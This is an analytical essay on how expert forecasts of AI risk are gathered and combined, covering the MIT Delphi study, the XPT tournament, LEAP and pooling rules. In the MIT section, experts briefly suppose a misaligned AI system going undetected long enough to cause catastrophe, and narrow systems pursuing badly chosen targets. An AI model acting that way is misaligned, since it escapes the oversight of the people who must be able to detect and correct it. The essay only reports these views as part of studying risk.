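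For that reason, Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to reach agreement on the anchors before anyone uses them to rate risks. It could remove the gap at $50 billion and settle whether losses add up over the years. It could also ask experts directly how many deaths are as bad as authoritarian lock-in. The answers would be value judgments, and AI specialists have no special authority over those.

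## The MIT expert study: who rated what, and how answers were combined

The order of the 24 risks depends on who rated them as well as on the severity scale. Saeri and colleagues looked for people with substantial knowledge of AI harms or professional experience with them. People could qualify with either at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI lab, a think tank or a government agency, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 who took part, 228 met both conditions. These conditions concerned AI risk in general, and the experts themselves declared whether they knew enough to rate a particular risk, such as environmental harm.

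### The panel

Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also recruited through a public volunteer form and their professional networks. They could track responses only for the database and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited completed the survey. They acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may worry more about AI than other experts do.

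The panel covered 37 countries but included few experts from outside the West. Of the 211 people who gave a region, 91 were in North America, 76 in Europe, 17 in Asia, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and two in Africa. Of the 227 who gave a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 54 at other research organisations, 12 for governments, and only nine for frontier AI companies, whose staff can see what new models do before anyone else. Including more experts from poorer countries or frontier AI companies might have changed the ratings for job displacement or dangerous capabilities, but it is hard to say in which direction.

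Many of the experts are among the paper's 188 authors, which gave them a reason to finish a long survey. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. A core team of five designed the study and analysed the anonymous answers.

### Three rounds in late 2025

Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of the group's ratings, other people's written comments, and language-model summaries of those comments. They could then revise their own ratings, which the survey had pre-filled from the previous round.

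Pre-filling saved time, but it makes an unchanged rating hard to interpret, because the expert may have reconsidered and kept the number or may have just clicked past it. The comments show that at least some experts reconsidered. One changed the scores for competitive dynamics after other comments persuaded them that severe accidents can often be traced to a race between developers. Another, rating overreliance, wrote "I stand by my prior estimates" and gave reasons.

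The feedback came mainly from people who chose to write comments. An example screen for misalignment shows a summary of 12 comments, although 125 experts had claimed expertise in that risk. One expert wrote a long comment arguing against a sentence in the AI-written summary that reported some experts' view that AI has no goals of its own. Dalkey's early experiments gave participants only numbers as feedback, so their modest support for Delphi does not extend to this kind of feedback.

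All of these judgments predate 2026. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) announced the results in June, about seven months after the last round. Some experts had extrapolated from the trends of 2025. One predicted that by 2030 models would reliably finish software tasks that take an engineer 40 to 80 hours, and based a high estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment partly on that prediction. Anyone who thinks AI has since advanced faster or slower than the experts expected has a reason to adjust the experts' estimates.

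### From individual answers to averages

For each risk, the researchers averaged the points that experts had put on each severity level, weighting every expert equally. A 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities therefore means that the experts who rated this risk put an average of 21.5 points out of 100 on catastrophe, the top level. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Delphi findings*, which introduces the study's interactive charts, describes the same figures as the percentage "who chose Catastrophic". That is a different statistic, since no expert had to choose a single level. An average of 21.5 could come from every expert putting about 20 points on catastrophe, or from about a fifth of them putting all 100 points on it and the rest putting none.

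The 95% confidence intervals come from bootstrapping. A computer randomly draws a new panel of the same size from the experts who answered, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the mean. It repeats this many times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results. This method estimates how much the mean would change with a different draw of similar experts. It does not account for a bias that the whole panel shares or for uncertainty about what the severity levels mean.

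### A different panel for each risk

Because experts rated severity only in their own fields, each risk had its own panel. The panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. In total, the experts claimed expertise 2,296 times, an average of more than eight risks per person. Many of them must therefore have been generalists with a working knowledge of several AI risks, rather than career specialists in one.

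As a result, the ranking compares panels as well as risks. The mean for any risk has two parts:

published mean = mean that all 272 experts would have given + panel effect

The panel effect is the difference between how the experts who rated a risk (its panel) scored it and how the whole group would have. Suppose all 272 experts would have rated risk A at 3.5 and risk B at 3.4. If A's panel is typical of the group but B's panel rates B 0.2 points higher than the whole group would, B scores 3.6 and ranks above A, which the whole group would have put first.

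Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may be especially worried about their own fields. If every panel exaggerated by the same amount, the scores would rise but the ranking would stay the same. There is no particular reason to expect the amounts to be equal. People may go into research on environmental harm or power centralisation because the problem alarms them, while someone may study transparency because it is technically interesting. Experts are not always alarmed about their own fields, either. One who had published on AI welfare thought it exceedingly unlikely that current methods would create a conscious system.

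Very small panel effects could reorder the top of the list, where only 0.05 separates first place from fifth. Moving five of an expert's 100 points from "substantial" to "severe" raises that expert's score by exactly 0.05. If one panel's members were typically that much more pessimistic than another's, that could account for the whole gap between first and fifth.

The comparison between the two scenarios avoids this problem because the same people rated each risk under both. Saeri and colleagues compared each expert's answers under business as usual and under pragmatic mitigations, and found a statistically significant reduction for all 24 risks. The finding that these experts expect mitigations to help is therefore much firmer than the order of the risks. An analyst could improve the order in the same way, by comparing two risks only among the experts who rated both. Each expert rated more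 than eight risks on average, so many pairs of risks should have enough raters in common.

The main argument for using specialists is that general forecasters may do worse. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. For example, one expert commenting on AI security explained that a language model processes an administrator's instructions and a user's in the same way, so only safeguards outside the model can keep them apart, and those safeguards make mistakes. Someone who does not know this could easily expect an ordinary software patch to solve the problem.

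The workload was another reason not to have every expert rate every risk. For each risk, an expert had to give two probability distributions and rate the vulnerability of seven kinds of actor, the responsibility of the same seven, and the vulnerability of 14 industry sectors. That makes 30 answers per risk, or 720 for all 24. Experts asked for all 720 would probably have given up or stopped thinking. But the researchers could have asked everyone for a quick severity rating of the same few risks, which would have shown which panels were harsher than others and by how much.

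### How firm the order is

The ranking of the leading five risks changes with the measure:

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Mean severity | Place among these five by chance of catastrophe | Share of experts who named it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 1st | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 4th | Not among the first five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 2nd | 26.8% |
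| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 3rd | 23.5% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 5th | Not among the first five |

Competitive dynamics drops from joint first to fourth when the table's five risks are ranked by chance of catastrophe. It would rank lower still among all 24 risks, because misalignment, which is not in the table, had a slightly higher chance. Saeri and colleagues do not treat the order of the five as important. Their executive summary names four risks as the most severe and omits competitive dynamics, even though that risk shares the highest mean.

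The gaps between the five means could also be due to chance in who joined each panel. If individual experts' scores typically differed from their panel's mean by half a point (an invented but plausible figure), a panel of 80 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.11 points, which is twice the gap between first place and fifth.

Two risks can differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe even if their confidence intervals overlap. The intervals for dangerous capabilities and false information overlap only slightly. A rough calculation from these intervals, treating the panels as separate samples, puts the difference at about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. The difference is therefore probably not due to chance alone, but it is the largest of the ten comparisons among the five risks, so it is the one most likely to look convincing by chance. The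 same calculation shows no clear difference between dangerous capabilities and weapons, power centralisation or competitive dynamics. Even a real difference in the ratings may reflect differences between the panels rather than between the risks.

A reader can be fairly confident that these experts regard dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation as among the worst risks. All three have high mean severity and a chance of catastrophe of at least 18%, which stays above 10% with mitigations, and all three are among the five most common top concerns. There is no good basis for saying which of the three is worst, or that the risk in fifth place is worse than the one in seventh.

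### The experts' top three concerns

The study contains a second ranking that avoids the problem of different panels. The researchers showed all 272 experts the full list and asked each to choose up to three risks that concerned them most over the five years. They did not ask for a full ranking because ordering 24 items is tiring and people do it badly towards the bottom of the list.

The experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often (26.8% of them), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer share a common set of facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%, one or two experts behind third place. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received about 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks received about twice that, but almost three-quarters of the experts did not choose it.

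A weakness of this format is that an expert's fourth-greatest concern does not count, so a risk that every expert placed fourth would come last. The severity ratings avoid this problem because each risk gets a score regardless of how the others are rated.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th on this list but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues think the difference may reflect either how vivid the risk is to outsiders or concerns that the severity scale doesn't capture.

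The comments contain some evidence for the second explanation. One expert who chose overreliance deliberately left out risks that society would probably bring under control, such as privacy breaches, and looked for harms that are hard to prevent or reverse. Another chose loss of human agency partly because it seemed likely to be neglected. Prevention, reversibility and neglect are sensible considerations when deciding what to work on, but the severity question did not cover them.

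The missing psychological column is another explanation, and may be the most important one for this risk. An expert could be very worried about emotional dependence or weaker social ties, which are both part of this risk's definition, and still give it a low severity rating without contradicting themselves.

The study's data might help decide between these explanations. If overreliance is a vivid risk mainly to outsiders, the 111 experts who rated its severity should have named it a top concern less often than the other 161 did. If the scale is at fault, many of those 111 should have named it a top concern and also rated its severity low. Without that test, it would be a mistake to trust one list over the other, because they differ in who answered, what was asked and the form of the answer. The twelve-place gap between them may also exaggerate the disagreement, since most risks have similar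 severity scores.

### How the list of risks shapes the order

In explaining the study's design, Saeri and colleagues write that their taxonomy was meant to be mutually exclusive, which mattered because experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks. They describe it more accurately in a footnote to the results, where they write that its compilers had put each risk under the most relevant heading "rather than treating them as mutually exclusive".

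Three of the 24 entries concern the spread of false beliefs. "False information" covers errors that AI systems make or spread inadvertently, "disinformation and influence" covers deliberate campaigns, and "loss of consensus reality" covers personalised content that leaves people without shared facts. The loss of a society's ability to hold a trusted election could fit under all three.

Dividing a concern in this way can keep it from ranking first in a vote. In a hypothetical vote for the top concern, 60 experts are most worried about false beliefs and 40 about weapons. If each concern has one entry, false beliefs come first. If the list divides false beliefs into three entries and the 60 votes split evenly, each entry gets 20 and weapons come first.

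Something similar may have happened in the MIT study, where disinformation received 22.1% and loss of consensus reality 21.6%. A merged entry would have received about 22% if the same people chose both, and stayed behind weapons and cyberattacks, but almost 44% if nobody chose both, and ranked first by a wide margin. The published percentages do not show how much the two groups overlapped. The weapons and cyberattacks entry gained from being broad. It covers malware, bioweapons, nuclear weapons and autonomous drones, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it spans everything from military programmes to individuals who misuse ordinary tools.

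Letting experts choose up to three risks can also favour a concern that is split across several of them. Saeri and colleagues print one comment, about AI making life easier for cybercriminals and fraudsters, under AI security vulnerabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and fraud and scams. The comment explains a top-three choice, so this expert apparently used all three votes on what was largely one worry.

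Splitting a risk into several entries affects severity ratings differently. Suppose that false beliefs could lead to catastrophe by three separate routes, each with a 4% chance, and that at most one of them will happen. A single entry covering all three has a 12% chance of catastrophe, above the study's 10% reference line, while three separate entries have 4% each and fall below it. But if experts count the whole danger under every related entry, all three get 12%, and one concern takes up three places on the list. The finding that 18 of 24 risks reach 10% therefore depends partly on how the list divides the subject. A list with 12 broader entries or 50 narrower ones would have given a different count and probably a different fraction.

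Job displacement is also split between two risks. The expert who gave the example of a million unemployed software engineers was rating inequality and unemployment, while another expert cited jobless software graduates when rating the devaluation of human effort. Lost jobs contribute to both scores, and no entry measures them alone.

Psychological damage is scattered even more widely across the risk categories. Experts mentioned suicides linked to chatbots when they discussed competitive dynamics and loss of human agency. One expert chose false information as a top concern because of "LLM psychosis", a popular name for delusions that develop during long conversations with a chatbot. Overreliance fits this harm best, but some of the evidence raised the scores of other risks. Overreliance's 20th place is therefore not the panel's verdict on psychological damage from AI.

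The list also ranks causes beside the harms they produce. One expert called competitive dynamics "upstream to many of the risks" in most of the other domains, and another described multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, as more of a catalyst than a separate risk. A cause can score at least as high as its worst effect, and higher if it has several effects, without adding any harm beyond those effects. Identifying the worst harm therefore requires a list that contains only harms. A cause may still deserve priority for intervention, because slowing a race between developers, for example, could reduce several harms at once, but choosing between interventions requires an estimate of how much harm each would prevent.

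### Where the experts disagreed

Saeri and colleagues report that expected severity for most risks was around "substantial", the middle level, but that experts disagreed sharply, and most of all, over how many points to give the top, catastrophic level. They also disagreed more about AI welfare, misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past losses give some guidance.

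Based on the confidence intervals and panel sizes, the experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe had a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 30 percentage points for the five leading risks. For dangerous capabilities, it was about 27 points, more than the mean of 21.5. Since no estimate can be below zero, the answers must be lopsided, with many low estimates and some very high ones.

The experts' comments on misalignment suggest why they disagreed. One doubted that any available AI tool could form its own goals. Another thought it quite likely that a misaligned system would go undetected long enough to cause a catastrophe. A third expected many narrow systems to each cause limited damage by pursuing a badly chosen target, such as user engagement, and so put more weight on the middle of the scale. These experts have different expectations of AI in 2030, and another round of histograms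 would probably not bring them to agreement.

The study defined consensus only for its ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. At least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and more than half had to equal it (the methods section gives a stricter figure of 60%). Saeri and colleagues set no threshold for severity because experts gave probability distributions, and the usual thresholds apply to single answers.

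That is a good reason not to use the same rule, but they could have used another, such as requiring 90% of a panel to put the chance of catastrophe within 10 percentage points of the median. Without any rule, a reader of the averages cannot tell whether the experts agreed. If 72 experts on a panel of 80 put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and the other eight put it at 90%, the mean would be 10.8%. The risk would then count among those with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, although nine out of ten experts thought the chance was far lower.

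## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: combining experts who disagree about rare disasters

An average can hide deep disagreement about a rare disaster. One alternative is to have the people who disagree debate each other and see whether either side convinces the other. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Its 169 participants forecast the chances of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. They included 89 experts on such risks and 80 superforecasters, people who had predicted accurately in earlier contests, mostly about political and economic events no more than two years ahead.

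### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, later in mixed teams, and finally with another team's arguments to consider. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. Unlike the MIT experts, who only read one another's comments between rounds, these participants could debate one another.

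Forecasting contests normally reward people for being right, but nobody in 2022 could tell which forecasts about 2100 were correct. A few months before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that such contests are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and suitable early proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

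For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Someone might put a risk at 5% but expect the superforecasters' median to be 1%. If that median turned out to be 0.9%, the 1% prediction would score well, whatever the true risk. The organisers reasoned that people who are good at predicting the views of other careful thinkers may also be good at predicting real events.

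The participants with the highest reciprocal scores, which measured how well they predicted other participants' estimates, gave lower estimates of every risk. This is weak support for the lower estimates because the scores may not have measured good judgment. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another's thinking. A participant who was right about a danger that most others dismissed could earn a high score only by knowing how many people disagreed.

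The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, and readers' comments below it add figures for individual causes. The AI figures come from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

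| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The organisers report that, in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. The two gaps in the table are almost the same when expressed as ratios. The experts' figure for extinction is about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. Whether AI is an unusually divisive risk therefore depends partly on whether disagreement is measured as a difference or a ratio.

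The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, giving it a 4% chance and AI a 2.13% chance. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. These rankings are compatible because a nuclear war could kill a billion people and still leave many survivors in remote places. A scale whose top level begins at a million deaths, like the one in the MIT study, cannot show this kind of reversal.

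Different judges can also rank the same risks in opposite orders. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction from an engineered pathogen. In *The Precipice*, published two years earlier, the philosopher Toby Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics more than 30 times as high as the risk from nuclear war, although he was estimating a broader outcome that includes permanent collapse.

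People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some people may be more alarmed than others about everything, which is one way panel effects could arise in the MIT ranking.

The participants also distinguished between how large a risk was and how much new money it should get. Both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to spend an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 more researchers, on preventing such disasters. After the tournament, the superforecasters were asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that had not yet spent anything on prevention, and they gave the largest share to nuclear risk. They may have thought that nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe but that AI was the more neglected problem in 2022.

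### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither side materially. Few participants changed their views much, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, because any feedback that could embarrass them was decades away.

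The format probably did not help. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement described slow written exchanges with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One had waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the details by then. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which many people regard such risks as a priority.

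The institute then tested whether closer engagement would do better. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. Each camp could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Misunderstanding and lack of effort therefore cannot explain most of the disagreement. The MIT researchers propose collaborations of this kind to settle disagreements that remained after the Delphi process, but this one left the two sides more than a hundredfold apart.

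Most of the disagreement between the superforecasters and the experts was about how dangerous advanced AI would be, rather than how soon it would arrive. A survey after the tournament partly tested this by asking people to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070, with AGI meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or transform society to a similar degree. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Only 21 to 23 experts answered these questions, so the ratios are rough.

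### What the first results show

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One of those outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

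Both groups also overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts more than the superforecasters. The experts' median forecast for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple formula that assumed no change, or another that extended the current trend.

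None of this settles who is right about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Someone can predict test scores well without knowing whether a much more capable system would be dangerous. The institute later reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems now match superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting questions. It has also launched a dashboard where such models estimate catastrophic risks, but the main evidence for trusting their estimates is again their skill on questions with early answers.

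Waiting until 2030 will not settle the disagreement either if no catastrophe happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance and another gives it 10%. If none happens, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and the second 90%. The ratio is about 1.11, so the result would favour the first forecaster only slightly. A catastrophe would favour the second by a factor of 1,000.

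Short-term questions are most useful for testing the beliefs that an estimate of a rare disaster depends on. The superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, and their poor forecasts of AI progress are a reason to doubt that figure. A higher chance of AGI would imply a higher risk of extinction, but the survey after the tournament suggests that this change alone would not raise the superforecasters' extinction estimate to the experts' level.

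### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single survey cannot show how experts respond as AI changes. In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly until 2028. *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of more than 300 experts (including computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists), along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that repeated questions may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise and identify the experts who respond best to new evidence.

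Different kinds of experts gave similar forecasts in the first three surveys. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance alone. Individual experts within each group disagreed widely. This suggests that a panel's mix of professions may matter less than which individuals join it, though the questions were about AI's progress and effects rather than disasters.

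The institute also corrected its wording of one early result after readers objected. It had reported that experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but the survey had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone could expect 23% of the panel to choose it while being almost certain that the scenario would not occur.

The panel turned to catastrophe in a survey between May and June 2026, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts' medians were:

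| AI-related catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports figures of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 with no assumption about the speed of AI progress. Different assumptions about that speed change the estimates by a factor of five or more. The MIT survey did not specify a speed, so some of its experts' disagreement about catastrophe may have been disagreement about how capable AI would be in 2030.

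The experts also had to decide what counts as an AI catastrophe. With rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who attributed more argued that AI is becoming part of every way a disaster could happen, while others treated most of those ways as separate dangers. The MIT experts had the same problem with fraud and cyberattacks, on a much smaller scale.

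### Three ways to pool five answers

When discussion leaves experts far apart, organisers who want one number still have to choose a pooling rule. The following example uses invented figures. Five experts estimate the chances of two equally severe disasters, X and Y:

| | Five experts' estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk X | 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 40% | 9.2% | 1% | 1.3% |
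| Risk Y | 5%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

With the same expert estimates, X ranks first by the mean and Y ranks first by the other two rules.

To take the geometric mean of odds, we first convert each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), so 40% becomes 0.667 and 1% becomes about 0.0101. We then multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives about 0.0129 for X. Dividing these pooled odds by one plus themselves converts them back into a probability, 1.3%. The result is close to an average of the experts' orders of magnitude.

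The argument for using the mean is that nobody knows which expert is right. If exactly one of the five has the correct probability, and each is equally likely to be that expert, the chance of disaster is the average of their estimates, 9.2%. A planner who wants to minimise expected deaths should then take the 40% estimate seriously, even though the other four experts reject it. The drawback is that this one estimate contributes 8 of the 9.2 percentage points, so if the expert who gave it misread the question, X ranks first because of an error.

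The median protects against such errors. If the most worried expert moved from 40% to 99%, the median for X would still be 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that taking the median of the tournament's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual forecasters. But the median can also hide a warning. It would stay at 1% even if the two most worried experts both moved to 99%, leaving two out of five almost certain of disaster.

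Supporters of the geometric mean of odds point out that it treats new evidence consistently. If the experts learn something that doubles everyone's odds, the result is the same whether the organisers pool the forecasts and then double the odds or let each expert update before pooling. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Pooling first raises X from 9.2% to 16.9%, while updating first gives 13.8%. The geometric mean also gives as much weight to a disagreement between 0.01% and 0.1% as to one between 1% and 10%, which suits people who think about rare events in orders of magnitude.

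The rule's weakness is its sensitivity to very low estimates. If one of the two experts at 0.1% said one in a billion instead, the pooled figure for X would fall from 1.3% to about 0.08%, while the mean would hardly change. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other experts answer. In the tournament, at least one superforecaster gave AI a zero chance of causing extinction by 2030, so the organisers would have had to drop or adjust that answer before using the rule.

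The mean and median can be far apart, as forecasts on the same question show. The superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or one in a million. In a comment on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, a member of the institute's staff gave the highest forecast in the first stage as 21.9%. If all 80 superforecasters answered, that forecast alone would make the mean at least 0.27%, or at least 2,700 times the median. Whether the mean or the median is better depends on whether that person knew something or made a mistake, which can't be determined by a formula.

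The choice of rule therefore depends on what the disagreement represents. The mean makes sense if the five numbers reflect rival theories of the world, one of which is roughly right, while the median or the geometric mean is better if they are noisy readings of the same evidence. The concerned and sceptical camps in the adversarial collaboration look more like rival theories. Giving their figures of 20% and 0.12% equal weight produces about 10% by the mean and 1.7% by the geometric mean of odds, neither of which is close to either camp's estimate. Several impossibility theorems show that no pooling rule has every desirable property, so a panel should at least publish the individual answers and check whether its ranking changes under a different rule.

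### Weighting experts by their performance

All three rules treat the experts as equals. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who developed his "classical model" at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well. Organisers have used his method for risks such as volcanic eruptions and accidents at nuclear plants.

Along with the questions of interest, the experts answer a set of test questions, often about ten, from the same field. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, which they should think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the truth. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

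An expert's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would fit that pattern at least as badly by chance. In a hypothetical test with 20 questions, the true answers for one expert fall into the four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which is a perfect fit and scores 1. For an overconfident expert, they fall into the four ranges 5 times each, so half of them lie outside the range meant to contain 90%, and the score is about 0.0001.

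The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a very broad background range. It is there because an expert could be well calibrated and still useless, for instance by always giving enormous ranges. The weight is the product of the two scores, and it is zero for anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off:

weight = calibration score × information score

Information scores usually differ much less than calibration scores, so the overconfident expert in the example would have almost no influence. The organisers then take a weighted mean of the experts' probability distributions.

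Testing this method on the questions used to set the weights would overstate its performance, so in 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke applied cross-validation to 33 studies. They set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. Equal weights did somewhat better on calibration alone, so the advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges. Narrower ranges help an engineer choose the height of a dam, but they are less valuable for assessing a possible catastrophe, where false precision may be the bigger danger.

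Performance weighting is hard to apply to an event that has never happened. A volcanologist can answer test questions about earlier eruptions, but there are no earlier AI catastrophes. Organisers could ask about AI benchmarks, cybercrime losses or the price of computing power, but they would have to assume that skill at these questions carries over to estimating the risk of catastrophe. The tournament's results give little support for that assumption. If accuracy is unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, weighting by performance will reduce the number of people whose estimates count without shifting the combined estimate in any consistent direction.

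The choice of test questions could also decide the answer. In the tournament, questions about AI progress would have favoured the experts, who thought AI more dangerous than the superforecasters did, while questions about hydrogen prices would have favoured the superforecasters. AI questions seem more relevant, but the organisers would have to defend that judgment.

Testing experts on very small probabilities would also take many questions. If an expert says 0.1% when the truth is 1%, an organiser would need about 300 independent questions of this kind to have a 95% chance of seeing even one event that exposes the error. The classical model is more promising for the measurable steps that might lead to a catastrophe, such as how quickly AI systems improve at a certain laboratory task. Estimates of whether those capabilities would lead to disaster would still rest on untested judgment.

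### The IDEA protocol

Mark Burgman and William Sutherland called for testing experts' estimates as strictly as data. Burgman also helped develop IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a procedure that falls between a Delphi study and an open debate.

Each expert first investigates the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and then a best guess. Starting with the extremes makes people consider reasons for both before they settle on a number. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers without names and leads a discussion about what the question means and what evidence each person used. Afterwards, each expert makes a second private estimate, which does not have to agree with the others, and the organisers combine these estimates, usually by taking the mean.

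Discussion could have solved some problems in the MIT study. In a live meeting, somebody would probably have asked whether the $100 billion threshold applied to one event or to five years of losses, and the facilitator could have given everyone the same answer. But confident speakers can sway the others, although the private second estimate limits this. A group of 120 people is also too large for one discussion, so organisers would need many small groups.

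The tournament had a similar sequence of private forecasts, discussion and revision, and its participants still disagreed at the end. Discussion is best at removing misunderstandings, so the protocol should work better for narrow questions on which experts share some evidence. For AI risk, such questions might resemble those in a 2025 pilot study by Malcolm Murray and colleagues, who gave experts results from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks for AI models, and asked them to use these to estimate probabilities for a risk scenario. Experts who disagree about such an estimate can at least discuss the same evidence, which is difficult when the subject is extinction.

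### How the MIT probabilities compare with the tournament's

Saeri and colleagues cite earlier forecasts for 2030 that range from 0.01% to 0.35%, and the lower figure matches the superforecasters' median in the tournament. The MIT panel's mean for dangerous capabilities is 21.5%, about 60 times the highest of these forecasts and about 2,000 times the lowest. As possible reasons for the gap, Saeri and colleagues mention that their definition of catastrophe is more lenient and that specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters with a proven record.

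The difference in definitions could explain much of the gap, since the tournament's threshold for deaths is 800 times the MIT study's. How much it matters depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger, which nobody knows for AI. Suppose the whole 21.5% referred to deaths. If the chance of a disaster is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of deaths, 21.5% at one million deaths becomes about 0.8% at 800 million. If it is inversely proportional to the number of deaths itself, the result is about 0.03%. The threshold alone could therefore account for most of the gap. The MIT study also counted $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, which could explain more of it.

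LEAP is a better comparison because its 2026 survey also asked about a much smaller event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a rough estimate of the chance of such an event by 2031, about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

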